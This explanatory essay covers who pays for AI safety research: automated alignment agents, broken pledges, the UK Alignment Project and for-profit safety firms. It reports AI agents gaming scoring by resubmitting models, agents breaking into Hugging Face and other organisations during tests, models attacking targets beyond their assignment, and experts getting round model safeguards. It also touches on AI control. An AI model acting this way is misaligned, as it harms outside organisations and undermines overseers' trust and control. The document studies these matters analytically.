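Companies have done more interpretability research than the simple theory would have predicted. They may expect it to help them fix models later, attract talented staff or reassure regulators, and some of their leaders are worried about catastrophe. Investors also see a market for it. Goodfire, which was founded to sell interpretability tools, raised $50 million in 2025 from investors including Anthropic.

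### Automated alignment researchers

AI could also make safety research cheaper. In the first section's example, a company turned down a project that cost 30 because it would capture only 20 of the benefit. If AI agents reduced the cost to 3, the company would gain 17 by going ahead, even though its share of the benefit hadn't changed.

In 2026 Anthropic published several studies in which AI systems did alignment research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that trains models to avoid faults such as sycophancy and political bias. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which followed in April, agents worked on how weaker models could supervise stronger ones. The largest study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), came out in August. Its agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten faults,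 including deception, sycophancy and invented facts, in small open models.

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received the model's scores on several benchmarks. It then tried again, and could build on the other agents' results. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the small model's mathematics, knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The researchers also hid one benchmark for each fault from the agents, to check that a method's improvements were not limited to the benchmarks the agents could see.

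The methods improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that the methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect score, depending on the fault. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help.

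The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the graphics processor, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, less than one researcher for an eight-hour day.

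Chen and colleagues also had a weaker Claude model train an unfinished version of a stronger one. This training closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The researchers measured only ten faults, and they used the same kind of test to choose the method and to judge it.

Cheap agents may skew research toward faults that have benchmarks. Companies already have commercial reasons to fix many of these, such as invented facts. When a fault is too new or too rare for a benchmark, agents have no score to improve. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. The monitoring system caught these attempts, but Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent could be harder to catch.

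*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), raises a deeper objection. It argues that important parts of alignment research have no clear test of success, so people and AI agents may overlook the same errors. A company could then be confident that it had aligned a new system when it hadn't, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone. If this is right, automation will lower the cost of easily checked research most and help least with the research that markets are already likely to neglect.

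### Pledges and reversals

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The team gave grants to outside researchers and published research on how weak models can supervise stronger ones, a subject that Anthropic's agents later worked on.

In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, which then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. The promise became more expensive to keep as ChatGPT grew, because much of the company's computing power could instead go to products and to training new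 models. The episode shows that outsiders could not enforce a promise of resources, or even check whether OpenAI was keeping it. It doesn't show that OpenAI stopped safety research, since the company had other safety staff.

Anthropic's retreat came under a different kind of pressure, from competitors. In 2023 it had promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy also commits Anthropic to publishing safety plans and risk reports. Dropping the pause in those cases is consistent with the race models, and it gives a rival deciding whether to slow down less reason to expect Anthropic to do the same.

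### After the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests.

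The companies responded within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its newest models for release, and delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI paused training again after further incidents. It also dropped the planned October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

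Some staff still thought the danger was too great. NDTV reported in September that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned before his shares vested and had warned that AI could kill everyone. Coxon gave up money to make his point, but one resignation is little evidence of how most researchers feel.

The incidents also led to some new safety work. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a test that gives a model a hacking exercise it can't solve without breaking the rules. It also reports that the biased reasoning behind the problem is less common in its newer models, probably because of changes to training, although it could not find a single cause.

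These pauses delayed the companies in a competitive market, so they are better evidence of a change in incentives than another pledge. But a pause is not research, and OpenAI's second pause suggests that its first repairs were not enough. It is also hard to tell whether the companies feared losing customers or being regulated.

Some people in the AI safety community have concluded that donors should shift their funding to research that no company is likely to do soon, or to work on policy. They argue that since the Hugging Face attack, companies have had much stronger commercial reasons to prevent such incidents, so charitable money for similar work mostly replaces company money. For example, if a company wants 100 units of protection against rogue agents and a foundation pays for published research that provides 10, the company pays for only 90 and the total is still 100. In Tsoy's model,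 business customers similarly cut back their own safety training when the provider does more.

A more controversial version is that preventing small incidents may do little good overall, because small incidents make companies and governments take the danger seriously. This assumes that people learn from small incidents before a large one happens. The record of other technologies is mixed, and Anthropic's tests did not catch the problem until after it had caused harm.

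### The Alignment Project

The British government's main attempt to pay for research that companies neglect is the Alignment Project, which AISI runs. In *The Alignment Project*, AISI asks applicants how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The first question is about AI control, which had only nine papers in the previous section's conference count.

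The project began in July 2025 with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, Transformer's main funder, had given to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. By the time the first grants were announced in February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million, enough to support about 60 projects in eight countries, according to the British science department's release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

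The applications provide some of the missing evidence on whether good proposals go unfunded. AISI received more than 800 from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 for relevance, feasibility and likely usefulness, and funded 60. The average grant was at most about £450,000, so the other 41 shortlisted projects might have cost another £18 million. If AISI turned them down for lack of money, that would be a sign of undersupply, but expert reviewers may have found them weaker. The number of applications suggests that many researchers will propose alignment work when someone offers to pay for it, including people in mathematics and economics who had not worked on it before, though some may have relabelled what they were already doing.

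AISI's *How to apply* gave researchers six weeks to submit their first proposals, and the grants followed less than seven months after the launch. That was fairly quick for a public programme, and much faster than with the American research budgets that Fieldhouse and Mertens studied. But by October 2026 the 60 projects had been running for less than eight months, which is far too short to judge their results.

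It is less clear how long the programme will last. In February, DSIT said that a second round would open in the summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications had closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

The Alignment Project is also only partly public. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also support it. One member of its advisory board works at Google DeepMind, and another, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Sharing costs like this may be a sensible way to pay for methods that every developer can copy, much as car insurers jointly paid for crash tests. But if one of the projects succeeds, nobody will be able to tell whether public or commercial money was responsible. It is also unknown whether OpenAI would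 otherwise have spent the £5.6 million on its own safety research.

### Government tests and other programmes

AISI's tests of new models have produced results sooner than most public research grants. Within a year of starting work in November 2023, the institute was testing leading models before their release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says its experts had found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested. But the safeguards were improving, and the time the experts needed rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. In September 2026 AISI reported on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested with some safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared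 with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model.

A company has little reason to publish results like these about itself, and its rivals could not have tested the model before release. AISI could test it only because OpenAI agreed. No British law requires developers to give the institute access, so it has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

Other programmes work on problems further from any product. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI. The programme aims to build a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI system's proposed actions against a mathematical model of the world and allow only those it could prove were safe enough. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025 with about $30 million from donors, is developing Scientist AI. This system would have no goals of its own and would estimate the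 probability that another system's action will cause harm. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) lists Scientist AI among the projects that the Alignment Project supports.

Trout suspects that exploratory research like this is undersupplied. The two programmes' work is hard to evaluate because it has so far produced mostly theory and early software. Neither programme is known to have produced a safeguard that works on a leading commercial model. A gatekeeper needs a model of the world good enough to predict what an action will do, and critics doubt that anyone can build such a model for something as complicated as a city or a financial market.

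The US National Science Foundation has funded research on more familiar problems. In 2023, about eight months after the call for proposals, it awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects in the programme that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. Several of the projects were on machines such as robots and self-driving cars. Academic groups like the ones it funded have published many papers, but it is difficult to trace what developers have done with them.

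Public and non-profit researchers also have much less computing power than companies. OpenAI's head has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, over three times LawZero's initial funding. Some useful work needs far less computing power. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues trained small open models on one graphics processor at a time, which many universities could afford, and Anthropic has published the software. But only Anthropic could have run the experiment on an unfinished version of its own leading model, because research of that kind depends more on access than on money.

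Political aims can change faster than research produces results. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias from its main concerns. A few months later the American government removed "safety" from its own institute's name. The White House also proposed that year to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, but Congress did not agree to a cut that large. Commercial priorities change too, as OpenAI's disbanded team shows, but a university that has just hired doctoral students for a five-year project is less able to adapt than a company.

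### For-profit safety companies

Some investors think the best way to get more safety research is to make it profitable. Ralston, in *How profits can drive AI safety*, argues that philanthropy and regulation alone can't make safety grow to the necessary size. He runs the Safe AI Fund, which invests in AI safety companies and also supports the Alignment Project. He compares AI safety to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that lets other companies do business online with more confidence. His fund's investments include a company that proves where an AI system is running and another that develops insurance standards for AI agents.

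Supporters of this approach say that revenue tests whether research is useful. A non-profit may spend years on a bad idea as long as it can persuade its donors, and nobody may notice if its results go unused. A company that sells a monitoring tool soon learns whether anyone wants it. It can also offer its staff shares and raise far more money than most charities. Hospitals and banks are more likely to use a product with customer support than to build their own tool from a research paper.

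Critics reply that customers mostly pay for what helps them now, so a company that starts with a broad idea of safety will gradually turn to whatever sells. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a safety mission and became a leader in the race to build the most capable models. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and their company now competes with it in that race. Both companies sell the models themselves, so neither is typical of start-ups that sell safety tools. Non-profits can also drift towards work that their donors like or that is easiest to publish.

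This disagreement is partly about what revenue measures. Sales are a good guide to the private return, but not to the benefit for people who don't buy the product. If a company can't sell a filter that stops chatbots from giving bad financial advice, the filter is probably not much use. But a method for preventing a worldwide catastrophe could be useful and still not sell, because each customer would receive only a tiny part of the benefit.

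A law can turn some of the second kind of research into the first. Once regulators require a test, developers have to buy it, as airlines had to buy wind-shear warning equipment. Until then, a start-up's sales depend on which harms AI users fear will affect them. Ralston himself thinks that profit alone is unlikely to deal with threats such as mass surveillance by governments using AI, or misaligned systems that endanger humanity, and that these require public investment.
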